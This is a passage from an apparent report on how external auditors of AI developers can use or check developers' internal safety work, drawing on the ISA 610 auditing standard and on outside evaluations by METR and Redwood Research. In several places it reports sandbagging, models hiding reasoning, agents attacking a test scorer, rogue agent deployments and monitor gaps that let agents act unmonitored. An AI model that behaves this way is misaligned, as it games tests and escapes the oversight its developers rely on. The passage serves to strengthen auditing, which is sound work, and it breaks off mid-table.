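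In the same model, how much work the external auditor should do also depends on the likely cost of lawsuits and regulatory penalties. This is a sensible account of how an audit firm decides, but a poor basis for deciding how much testing an AI safety claim needs. AI auditors don't yet have a settled regulator or a history of liability, so the expected penalty for a careless audit may be small even when the possible harm to the public is very large. An auditor who followed the model might then test too little.

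Desai, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function*, studied how auditors weigh evidence about an internal audit function. Auditors responded more strongly to negative evidence than to positive evidence, and their bad opinions were harder to change than their good ones. The researchers think a decision aid based on the 2010 model would help most when the evidence conflicts, as it usually does at an AI developer.

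All three formal models concern the strength of the internal auditors, so they complement the trial arithmetic, which takes that strength as given. They are mainly useful for showing which errors in the auditor's assumptions would matter most, and none of them provides a number that an AI auditor could use for a particular red team.

### AI Assurance Levels

The auditor chooses a target level of audit risk before applying the audit risk model. Auditors can use the four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues to choose that target and to tell readers how much of the audit depends on trusting what the company says.

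| Level | What the auditor takes from the company | What the auditor does directly | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written statements about the organisation and training, largely at face value | Runs private tests and limited red-teaming over weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Internal documents, as a guide to where to look; the assumption that samples are representative | Reproduces a sample of internal evaluations, red-teams extensively and interviews staff over months | $1 million or more |
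| AAL-3, high | Little beyond the assumption that the monitoring works as intended | Monitors training and releases continuously for years, with full access to the models | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Almost nothing; the auditor plans for active deception | Checks hardware and tamper-evident logs, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

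Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

At AAL-1, an auditor can test the model directly but can do little to check what the company says about itself. The auditor might report, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Trusting the company's statements at this level is different from reliance under ISA 610, where the auditor first evaluates the internal auditors and then checks their work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields.

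AAL-2 comes closest to reliance in the accounting sense. The auditor uses the company's documents to work more efficiently but bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence. By reproducing a sample of internal evaluations, the auditor can check whether staff ran them as described, and can catch a company that published only its favourable results. This method won't detect problems in evaluations outside the sample, or a skilled fraud.

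Reproducing a test also reproduces its flaws. At AAL-2, the auditor therefore also uses access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in tests. In the trial example, this is the different kind of test that makes an otherwise unreachable target achievable. An engagement that reproduced the developer's evaluations without this work would be much weaker than its AAL-2 label implied.

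The wording of the auditor's conclusion also changes with the assurance level. Brundage and colleagues give an example for AAL-2 in which the auditor "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations and confirmed the release gate was followed". This conclusion covers the two kinds of internal work that are easiest to check, and it describes what the company did without judging whether the model is safe.

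The levels cover the whole company, not only its best-known model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a sound finding about one system and wrongly extends it to the company. A developer may have a well-guarded public product and also an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. An auditor who uses only the internal work the company offers is likely to make this mistake, because staff usually prepare the most complete files for the models they publish.

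### Whether the strict rule makes the gravest claims unauditable

Critics could object that ISA 610 fails where AI auditing matters most. A claim about catastrophic harm is a significant risk, so the auditor can use internal work only for procedures that involve limited judgment. But the best evidence for such a claim comes from expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which take a great deal of judgment, and outsiders can't match the developer's resources for gathering it. If a dangerous failure shows in one trial in 10,000, an auditor working alone would need about 23,000 trials to reach a detection risk of 0.10. On this view, an auditor who follows the rule must either replace a good internal test with a worse external one or give no opinion.

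An auditor can use the developer's computers without relying on the developer's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to give auditors technical support and enough computing power to run and repeat tests. They also want the tests to run in secure environments where the developer can't observe or influence them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial of such an arrangement using OpenMined's PySyft software, though only on small systems that were not in production use.

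Engineers' knowledge of elicitation, or how to draw out a model's abilities, is harder for an auditor to use. The most promising way to use it is to design tests jointly. The auditor would choose the claim, the pass mark and the kinds of attack, and the developer's engineers would advise on elicitation and run the sessions while the auditor watched. ISA 610 already encourages some coordination. Under paragraph A24, the external and internal auditors may discuss the timing of the work, how to select items and how large the samples should be. If they do this before the developer's staff begin testing, the external auditor can influence the judgments that would otherwise make the finished work unusable.

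Joint design has drawbacks, however. Under paragraph 30, internal auditors may not assist directly with high-risk procedures that take more than limited judgment, so the auditor would have to make the difficult decisions during the session, not just approve them afterwards. A developer that knows the test in advance can also prepare the model for it. The IAASB considers it unsuitable for internal auditors to choose unannounced procedures, and an AI auditor should likewise keep some of the tests secret. The experiment by Pike and colleagues also found that auditors who helped to plan internal work were slower to doubt it, so someone else should review the results.

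The auditor could more easily give a narrower opinion that the developer ran its biological evaluations as described, used the released version of the model and followed its own release rules, without concluding that the model gives no serious help. Most of the evidence for this opinion comes from the top rows of the grading table, where reliance is safest. The opinion would cover much of the procedural part of the Illinois audit. It would not show whether the model is dangerous, though a company's press release might obscure this. The auditor's report should therefore state the question it leaves unanswered as prominently as the one it answers.

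Where even a narrow opinion would mislead, the auditor can disclose a limit on the scope of the audit. Under IFAC's rule for financial audits, an auditor who can't obtain reasonable assurance must decline to give an opinion or withdraw if a qualified opinion would not be enough. The auditor's response should depend on the cause. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences. If nobody knows how to test for the danger, declining to give an opinion is more honest because it doesn't imply misconduct by the developer.

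These replies only partly answer the critic. For some claims, such as that a model will never turn against its operators, an auditor probably can't give reasonable assurance today under any of them. But relaxing the rule would not create the missing evidence, because the developer's staff face the same shared flaws and rare failures. An auditor who relied on a clean internal report would be signing an opinion with the same uncertainty.

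The objection is stronger where the internal test is better than anything an outsider can run. The American standard AS 2605 suits that case because it lets the auditor consider internal results on highly subjective matters alongside direct tests. An AI auditor could follow it by running a smaller independent search for attacks, reporting the results next to the red team's, and explaining any difference. The red team's work would then make the audit better informed, but it would not shorten it, because the auditor would still run all the direct tests originally planned.

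## Checking internal work before using it

An auditor who plans to replace some tests with a developer's internal work has to examine that work first. ISA 610 sets out how to do this in financial audits, and an AI auditor has to adapt the standard's methods to transcripts and models.

### Reading, asking and watching

Under paragraph A25, the external auditor should talk with the internal team throughout the audit, and the team should report significant matters as they come up. Suppose red-teamers discover halfway through an exercise that they have been attacking an older filter than the one the company will release. If they tell the auditor at once, the auditor can change the audit plan, whereas waiting until the final report may leave no time to test the new filter.

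The IAASB also suggests questioning the staff, watching them work, and reviewing their work programme and working papers. In a red-team exercise, the auditor could ask each tester separately which attack they would try next with another week. The auditor could also sit beside a grader marking transcripts, or trace one session from the test plan to the sentence in the report that depends on it. These checks are limited because people probably grade more carefully when an auditor is watching, and working papers contain only what somebody chose to write down.

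Reperformance, or repeating the work independently, gives more persuasive evidence. Under paragraph A30, the auditor doesn't have to reperform work in every area, but is expected to focus on areas where the internal team used the most judgment and the risk of error is highest. For a red team, those are the sessions with ambiguous replies. A hurried auditor may be tempted to check the plain refusals instead, because each takes only a few seconds.

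### Regrading, rerunning and writing new tests

Paragraph A30 lets the auditor examine items that the internal team has already examined or, if that isn't possible, enough similar items that the team has not examined. A safety test consists of a prompt, the model's reply and a grade, so an auditor of an AI developer can reperform it in three ways.

| Operation | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it can't show |
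|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Marks stored transcripts again | Whether staff scored the replies correctly | Whether the model would reply the same way again |
| Rerunning | Runs the same tests on the same model version | Whether the result reproduces | Whether the tests covered the danger well |
| New tests | Writes and runs fresh tests of the same kind | Whether the result holds beyond the developer's own questions | Whether staff ran and scored their own tests correctly |

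Regrading old transcripts takes the least work, since it needs only the logs. Rerunning the tests needs the exact model version and its surrounding software, which a developer may no longer have. If the model has changed, the auditor can still regrade the old transcripts and write new tests for the current version, but can't directly check whether the old result was right.

Regrading stored transcripts, rerunning the tests or asking new questions does not by itself show that the developer's elicitation was strong enough. If staff gave the model too little time or poor instructions, the transcripts will contain weak answers, and a regrader will correctly mark them as weak. A rerun or new questions with the same setup will produce more weak answers.

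### Regrading 60 of 400 sessions

Suppose a red team has logged 400 sessions against a misuse filter and graded eight of them as successful attacks. The auditor picks 60 sessions at random and has a specialist regrade them using the developer's grading rules. The specialist should not see the original grades, because people tend to agree with a grade they have already seen.

If the specialist finds no misgraded session in a sample of 60, the overall error rate could still be above zero. Auditors usually set an upper limit by finding the highest error rate that would produce a sample with no errors at least one time in twenty. If staff misgraded a proportion *p* of all sessions, the chance of drawing 60 correctly graded ones would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 4.9 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that staff misgraded no more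 than about 4.9 per cent of sessions.

Whether 4.9 per cent is good enough depends on the claim. If the developer says that fewer than 10 per cent of attacks succeed, the claim would still hold, because the true rate would be at most about 7 per cent even if every misgraded session was actually a success. The auditor can then accept the scoring and move on to a rerun or new tests. If the developer had instead graded every session a failure and claimed that no attack worked, the clean sample would support the claim much less strongly. If four of the 400 sessions were actually successes, a random sample of 60 would miss all four slightly more than half the time. The auditor would do better to regrade all 400, which would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each.

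If the specialist finds three misgraded sessions, the observed error rate is 5 per cent and the upper bound rises to about 12 per cent. Adding the 2 per cent that staff reported gives about 14 per cent, so the results no longer support a claim of fewer than 10 per cent. The auditor should read the three sessions to see which way the errors went and whether they share a cause. Staff overstated the danger if they marked harmless replies as successes, and understated it if they marked real successes as failures. A single error of the second kind would refute a claim that no attack worked.

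At this stage the red team should have a chance to reply. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. For example, the team might show that the specialist misread a technical term. If all three errors came from one grader, the auditor could regrade everything that person marked and check a fresh sample of the rest. If they came from different graders and different kinds of attack, the auditor should regrade all the sessions or stop using the score.

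An auditor who enlarges the sample instead would need 93 more sessions without another error to bring the upper bound back below 5 per cent. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the chance of this is less than one in a hundred. Adding sessions until the figure looks acceptable also invalidates the bound.

Three errors also cast doubt on the team's other work, including work nobody has regraded. If the same people graded the biological evaluation, the auditor has a specific reason to check more of it.

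A random sample mostly contains sessions that are easy to grade. If staff marked 40 of the 400 sessions as partial successes, a random sample of 60 would include only about six of them, although these are the sessions where judgment mattered most. The auditor could also regrade all 40 and report those results separately, since the 4.9 per cent bound applies only to the random sample.

An auditor may want to use a model to regrade transcripts, because reading hundreds of long ones is slow. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a preprint on grading the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that a model from the same vendor shares the blind spots of the model it grades and tends to favour it. It also argues against averaging graders from several vendors, because the worst grader's failures on rare cases carry over into the average. The preprint promotes its own grader, corrected by a psychologist, so an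 auditor should test the argument by comparing the model's grades with a human expert's on some of the same transcripts.

### Why a rerun gives a different answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Lowering the randomness doesn't fully prevent this. *AgentTrust* (2026), which tested safety checks on AI agents, notes that the provider of one model it used doesn't guarantee identical results even at the lowest randomness setting, so it reports the median of five repetitions.

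*scBench-Long* (2026), a test of long biology tasks, shows how much results can vary between runs. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, attempted 21 tasks three times each. It passed eight tasks at least once, six at least twice, and only two every time. Its 16 passes in 63 attempts average about five tasks per run, so two honestly conducted runs could give similar totals even if the model passed different tasks in each.

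The same results give very different scores depending on how the developer summarises them. Counting tasks passed at least once gives 38 per cent, averaging gives 25 per cent, and counting only tasks passed every time gives about 10 per cent. If the developer's warning threshold were 30 per cent, the model would cross it only under the first method. An attacker can usually try again, so the first method is often the most relevant for a dangerous ability. An auditor who reruns the test must use the developer's scoring method to check the reported figure, and then judge whether that method was right for the claim.

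An auditor can also fail to reproduce a real attack by chance. Suppose a red-teamer reports that a disguise gets past the filter in one attempt out of 20, and the auditor tries it 20 times without success. If the true rate is 5 per cent, all 20 attempts would fail about 36 per cent of the time, so the failed rerun is poor evidence that the attack doesn't work. The auditor would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

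A rerun can also reproduce a wrong result. If the developer and the auditor each make 100 attempts, a filter that lets through one attempt in 100 would still block all 200 about 13 per cent of the time.

Before rerunning a developer's test, an auditor should decide how large a difference from the developer's score would matter. The auditor should also run the test more than once to see how much the audit results vary. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reruns every model in its comparison of harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions, runs its tools and manages its memory. Readers can therefore compare the gap between two harnesses with the gap between two runs of the same harness. If an auditor's score differs from the developer's by no more than two audit runs differ from each other, the difference is not evidence of an error.

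### Matching a score is not enough

Elicitation is also hard to judge because the same model can perform differently in different harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven harnesses and found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness for nine models, and 39.2 points for Qwen. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, in which changing only the harness software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An auditor who reran either model only in the weaker harness would confirm the lower score without learning that the model can score higher.

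*What Does a Harness Buy?* found smaller effects. Averaged over seven models, its three harnesses did not differ from one another on a set of hard tasks. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses on a single model were within 5 points. The large gaps elsewhere may come mostly from a poor fit between a particular model and harness. The paper also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

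An auditor's harness is at least as likely as the developer's to fit the model poorly, because the developer's engineers know the model better. If the auditor's harness produces a lower score than the developer's on a test of dangerous abilities, the auditor may have connected it badly. A higher score is much more informative, because the model must have the ability if the grading is right and the answers didn't leak.

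The auditor can look for weak elicitation by keeping the tasks the same and changing the set-up, for instance by allowing more time, memory or attempts, or by using a different harness. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the limits on memory and working time raised the share of coding tasks solved at the first attempt by roughly 5 to 10 per cent across models. If a similar change moved a biological score past the developer's threshold, the developer's figure would be reproducible but useless as a measure of what the model can do. If the score stays the same, the auditor has ruled out weak elicitation only for the changes it tried.

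### Published reproductions of developers' results

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* also contains the closest thing to a large-scale check of developers' scores. It ran models in a single harness, with small adjustments for each model family, and compared the results with published figures, mostly from the developers' own model cards. The scores matched within confidence intervals for 61 of 66 combinations of model and test. This suggests that developers generally report coding scores that outsiders can reproduce. But a match within a wide interval is weak evidence, and coding scores are public, competitive and easy to grade, so the result is weak evidence that red-team findings would also reproduce.

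The best-known mismatch concerns OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed a score above 25 per cent in December 2024, but Epoch found around 10 per cent when it tested the released model in April 2025, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI had probably reached the higher figure with a version that used more computing power than the one it launched. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch's figure.

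Both numbers could therefore be accurate for different set-ups. A reader who wanted to know how well the product did mathematics needed the 10 per cent figure. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous ability, the higher score would have mattered too, because it showed what the model could do with more spending on computing. An auditor who tested only the released configuration would have missed that ability. The developer would also have had the opposite incentive, since a company benefits from a high score in mathematics but a low one in bioweapons.

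FrontierMath is another example of using new tests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. An outsider can use the holdout to check whether a high score depends on the developer having seen the questions. Fifty questions give only a rough answer, because a model that solved five could have a true success rate between about 3 and 22 per cent.

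Broader counts suggest that such checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards*, which covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, found that 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases. Some of those gaps are probably due to chance, and people may be more likely to retest a score that looks wrong. But the gaps are still too common for an auditor to assume that a second test would confirm a single published score.

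Developers also publish too little for outsiders to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* looked at results that both a developer and an outside party had reported. The outside reports filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, such as the model's settings and the prompt template, while the developers' reports filled in none. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Unreleased models, which outsiders cannot download, will be independently checked only if an auditor has access to them.

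Developers' policies don't fill this gap. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's safety framework 25 per cent on third-party replication. In the version they examined, OpenAI said it would work with outside evaluators when it thought a release needed deeper testing, but it did not explicitly commit to having an evaluation replicated unless its Safety Advisory Group asked.

### When the developer's staff run tests for the auditor

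Some tests are impractical for an external auditor to run alone. The developer may keep a version of the model without safeguards on a system that only its engineers can operate, or a test may need software that takes months to learn. One solution is direct assistance, in which the developer's staff run the test under the auditor's supervision.

ISA 610 allows direct assistance only from internal auditors, each of whom must meet its conditions. Under paragraphs 27 and 28, the external auditor must ask the internal auditors about interests and relationships that could affect their objectivity. An internal auditor who faces a significant threat to objectivity or lacks the competence for the task may not help.

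Paragraph 33 requires two written agreements before the work starts. The company must agree to let the internal auditors follow the external auditor's instructions and not to intervene in their work. The internal auditors must agree to keep specified matters confidential and to report any threats to their objectivity. For an AI test, confidentiality would have to include keeping the external auditor's questions from colleagues who train the model, because training on the questions would invalidate the test.

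The external auditor must keep significant judgments, high-risk work that takes more than limited judgment, and matters that the internal auditors themselves report on. Paragraph 30 also reserves decisions about how far to use internal audit for the external auditor, since internal auditors who helped with them would be assessing their own department. The IAASB adds that internal auditors should not handle discussions of fraud risks or manage confirmation requests sent to outsiders. An AI auditor who wants to check a contractor's red-team results should therefore write to the contractor directly instead of asking the developer's staff to pass on the answer.

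The external auditor must supervise the helpers more closely than its own team, and paragraph 34 requires it to check some of their work against the underlying evidence. The auditor must also tell the board how much help it plans to use, so that both can agree the amount is not excessive, and must record who reviewed the work and when.

### Countries that ban direct assistance

Australia, the United Kingdom and Ireland don't allow direct assistance in audits of accounts. The AUASB deleted the relevant paragraphs from Australia's version of the standard. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) and the Irish regulator, IAASA (2022), also apply the ban to other auditors whose work the main auditor uses, including those overseas. American rules, including the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' section on internal auditors, allow it.

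Regulators have recently extended the bans on direct assistance beyond accounts. Australia's board decided in January 2025 to prohibit it in the assurance of sustainability reports (AUASB meeting highlights, 2025). The FRC made the same change for the UK in its *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2025). It reasoned that internal auditors are not independent of the company, so their help could reduce the confidence that outside assurance gives the market. Both countries still let the external auditor use finished internal work after evaluating and checking it.

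Objections to the ban came mostly from bodies that wanted to use scarce expertise. CIPFA, the British institute for public finance accountants, argued that sustainability assurance needs skills that ordinary auditors may lack, and that the ban could deny readers a fuller assurance report. Others told the FRC that the ban could discourage cooperation and lead to duplicated work. IIA-AU's *AuASB Consultation* (2024), from the Australian internal auditors' institute, called the reasoning behind the original ban a misconception, though the institute's members would gain work and status if the ban ended.

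The bans don't cover audits of AI safety claims, but both sides' arguments apply to those audits, and more strongly than to sustainability reports. CIPFA's argument is stronger because no outsider has the skill or access needed for some tests, and the FRC's because people who worry about AI developers want evidence that doesn't come from the developer. A sensible compromise is to allow direct assistance only for tests that the auditor can't run alone, and to identify those tests in the published report.

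### Tests that only the developer's staff can run

Suppose a developer claims its new model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon, but lets only its own engineers run the version without safeguards. The auditor would write the questions or choose them from a private set, fix the number of attempts and the pass mark, and give the engineers the questions at the start of the session. The engineers would run the test while the auditor watched. The logs would go straight to storage that the engineers can't edit, with a record of the exact model version, and the auditor's own biologist would grade the replies.

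People who ran the developer's original test should not help the auditor check it. A red-teamer who told the board last month that the model was safe would have a reason to avoid contradicting that result. A small team of specialists may have nobody else who can do the job. The auditor would then have to choose between using a helper with a conflict of interest and skipping the test, and should tell readers which it did.

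The auditor also needs a way to detect weak effort by the engineers. The auditor could first have them run the same questions on an older model that the auditor has already tested independently. A much lower score than the auditor's own would suggest a faulty set-up or weak effort. A matching score would suggest that the set-up and procedure work, but the engineers could still try less hard on the new model, where more depends on the result.

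Elicitation is the hardest part to delegate under these rules, because deciding whether to rewrite the instructions again or accept that the model can't do the task takes a lot of judgment, so the auditor has to do it. The auditor could set a budget in advance, such as three harnesses, five versions of the instructions and 50 attempts per question, and invite the engineers to suggest improvements, but would decide which suggestions to try and when to stop. An auditor who doesn't know enough to make those decisions can't use direct assistance to make up for it, and would need an independent specialist present.

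## How outside evaluators have used developers' work so far

ISA 610 does not bind outside evaluators of AI developers, so they have had to decide for themselves what to accept from a developer and what to check. Some have only read a developer's draft report, while others now have desks in a developer's offices.

### Producing facts and analysing a company's evidence

An outside evaluator can test a model or analyse evidence the developer has already gathered. Testing requires little from the developer beyond the model and the tools to run it. Analysis can cover far more, including training data and internal incidents, but the evaluator will reach wrong conclusions if the developer's records are false or incomplete.

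OpenAI's early outside testing mostly produced new findings. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported tests of unreleased models in which outside teams use their own methods to examine a particular dangerous ability. In 2025, outside teams tested GPT-5 in areas including deception, cyberattacks, planning laboratory work and working independently for long periods. OpenAI treated these results as a supplement to its own evaluations, so the outside tests did not depend on the internal ones.

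The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, published a technical report on third-party assessments in 2025. The report distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which an outsider checks whether a developer's own evaluation was sound, from assessments that add methods or expertise the developer lacks. The outsider could do this check by rerunning the evaluation or only by reading how the staff ran it, and reading alone would not be enough under ISA 610. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so an auditor should find out which of the two a developer means by confirmation.

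The external review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is an example of confirmation by reading. OpenAI released the models with open weights in August 2025, so anyone could retrain them for harmful purposes. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. Repeating this work would have taken a lot of computing power and skill, so OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method instead.

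According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent, and added a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The review improved the test, but the reviewers did not do the retraining themselves, so they could not establish whether OpenAI's engineers had tried as hard as they said. That was the main uncertainty, because weak retraining would have made the model look safer than it was.

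### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The report considered nine ways a model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the most detailed early example of an outsider judging a developer's whole argument instead of a single test.

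Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

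METR did not run new tests for the review, but it drew on its own earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete. The argument rested partly on the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, and because of these measurements METR did not have to take Anthropic's word for that.

For other assumptions, METR asked Anthropic to confirm an assurance checklist, a list of statements that METR's conclusion would depend on. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to sign written representations, which international auditing standards require but don't accept as sufficient evidence on their own. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers don't know what the company confirmed.

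METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything revealing. It also thought Anthropic was too quick to treat the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans.

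An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The revisions improved Anthropic's published argument, but readers see only the corrected version, so a developer whose first draft was careless could receive as favorable a review as one whose first draft was sound.

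METR's reviewers expected verification to become more important and acknowledged that their practices at the time would not stop a developer from gaming the review. METR examined sample data and questioned staff, but its account does not describe repeating Anthropic's own tests, a step ISA 610 would require.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public report. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. In its March 2026 review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and applied the same four criteria. These checks give readers who trust METR some protection against selective publication.

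In a later review, METR (2026) found some of a developer's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

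METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. An external auditor who finds internal work inadequate should likewise set it aside and look for evidence elsewhere. The absence of public reports is weak support, though, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

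METR published this review alongside a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to start with the original. Readers can therefore see what was wrong before the company fixed it, which they could not do with the gpt-oss review or the 2025 pilot. Other evaluators could do the same with little extra work.

### One assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered the companies as a whole and was not tied to the release of a new model.

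Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. METR ran its own evaluations of these models and of public ones. It relied on the companies for information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and drew on a separate exercise in which an outsider working inside Anthropic attacked the company's defences. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make those deployments highly robust against shutdown.

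This assessment sensibly combined new facts with company evidence. METR could test what the agents could do, but it had much less chance to check whether a company's monitoring covered all its agents, which probably mattered as much to the conclusion.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they had to approve the release of their non-public information, and any company could leave silently before giving that approval. This is a serious weakness because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave. All four named participants stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company joined and left.

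METR also disclosed how its relationships with the companies had affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A financial auditor may also drop a point that the evidence doesn't support, but would be in trouble for doing so to protect a relationship. METR deserves credit for its openness, but readers still can't judge the claims it left out.

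### Investigating OpenAI from its own records and code

Outside investigators could not reproduce the central facts of the Hugging Face break-in, so METR and Redwood Research worked from OpenAI's records of what the agents had done and written. METR concluded in its August 2026 report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed more interested in understanding how the test's scorer worked than in stealing its answers.

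The count of agents depends on how complete the logs were. The conclusion about motive also depends on whether the agents' written reasoning was honest, and Anthropic later found in experiments on its own incidents that such reasoning can mislead. OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. An investigator can't tell from the logs alone whether the company left some out, and would need to check them against an independent record, such as the victim's logs or the bills for computing time.

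In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood also attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's devices and an escort. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

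Two outside researchers found serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, even though OpenAI's staff knew the system far better. This is strong evidence for letting outsiders attack a control directly instead of reading the results of the company's own tests. It is much weaker evidence about the monitoring system today, because OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise and the researchers assessed the version in place on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

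OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redacted information. Readers of the summary therefore have to trust the evaluators on how serious the faults were and OpenAI on whether it fixed them. To use this work, an auditor would need the full report and would have to test the fixes.

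### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

In autumn 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was responsible for much of the speedup.

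METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". An outsider with only published documents could not have made this comparison. ISA 610 requires the same kind of comparison.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have read it differently.

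Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to achieve it. This concern is reasonable, and financial auditors don't publish their working papers either. In the United States, however, the PCAOB can inspect those papers, and nobody has equivalent power over METR's.

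### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The November study was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, which the company began after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also lists access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish, as requirements.

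Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
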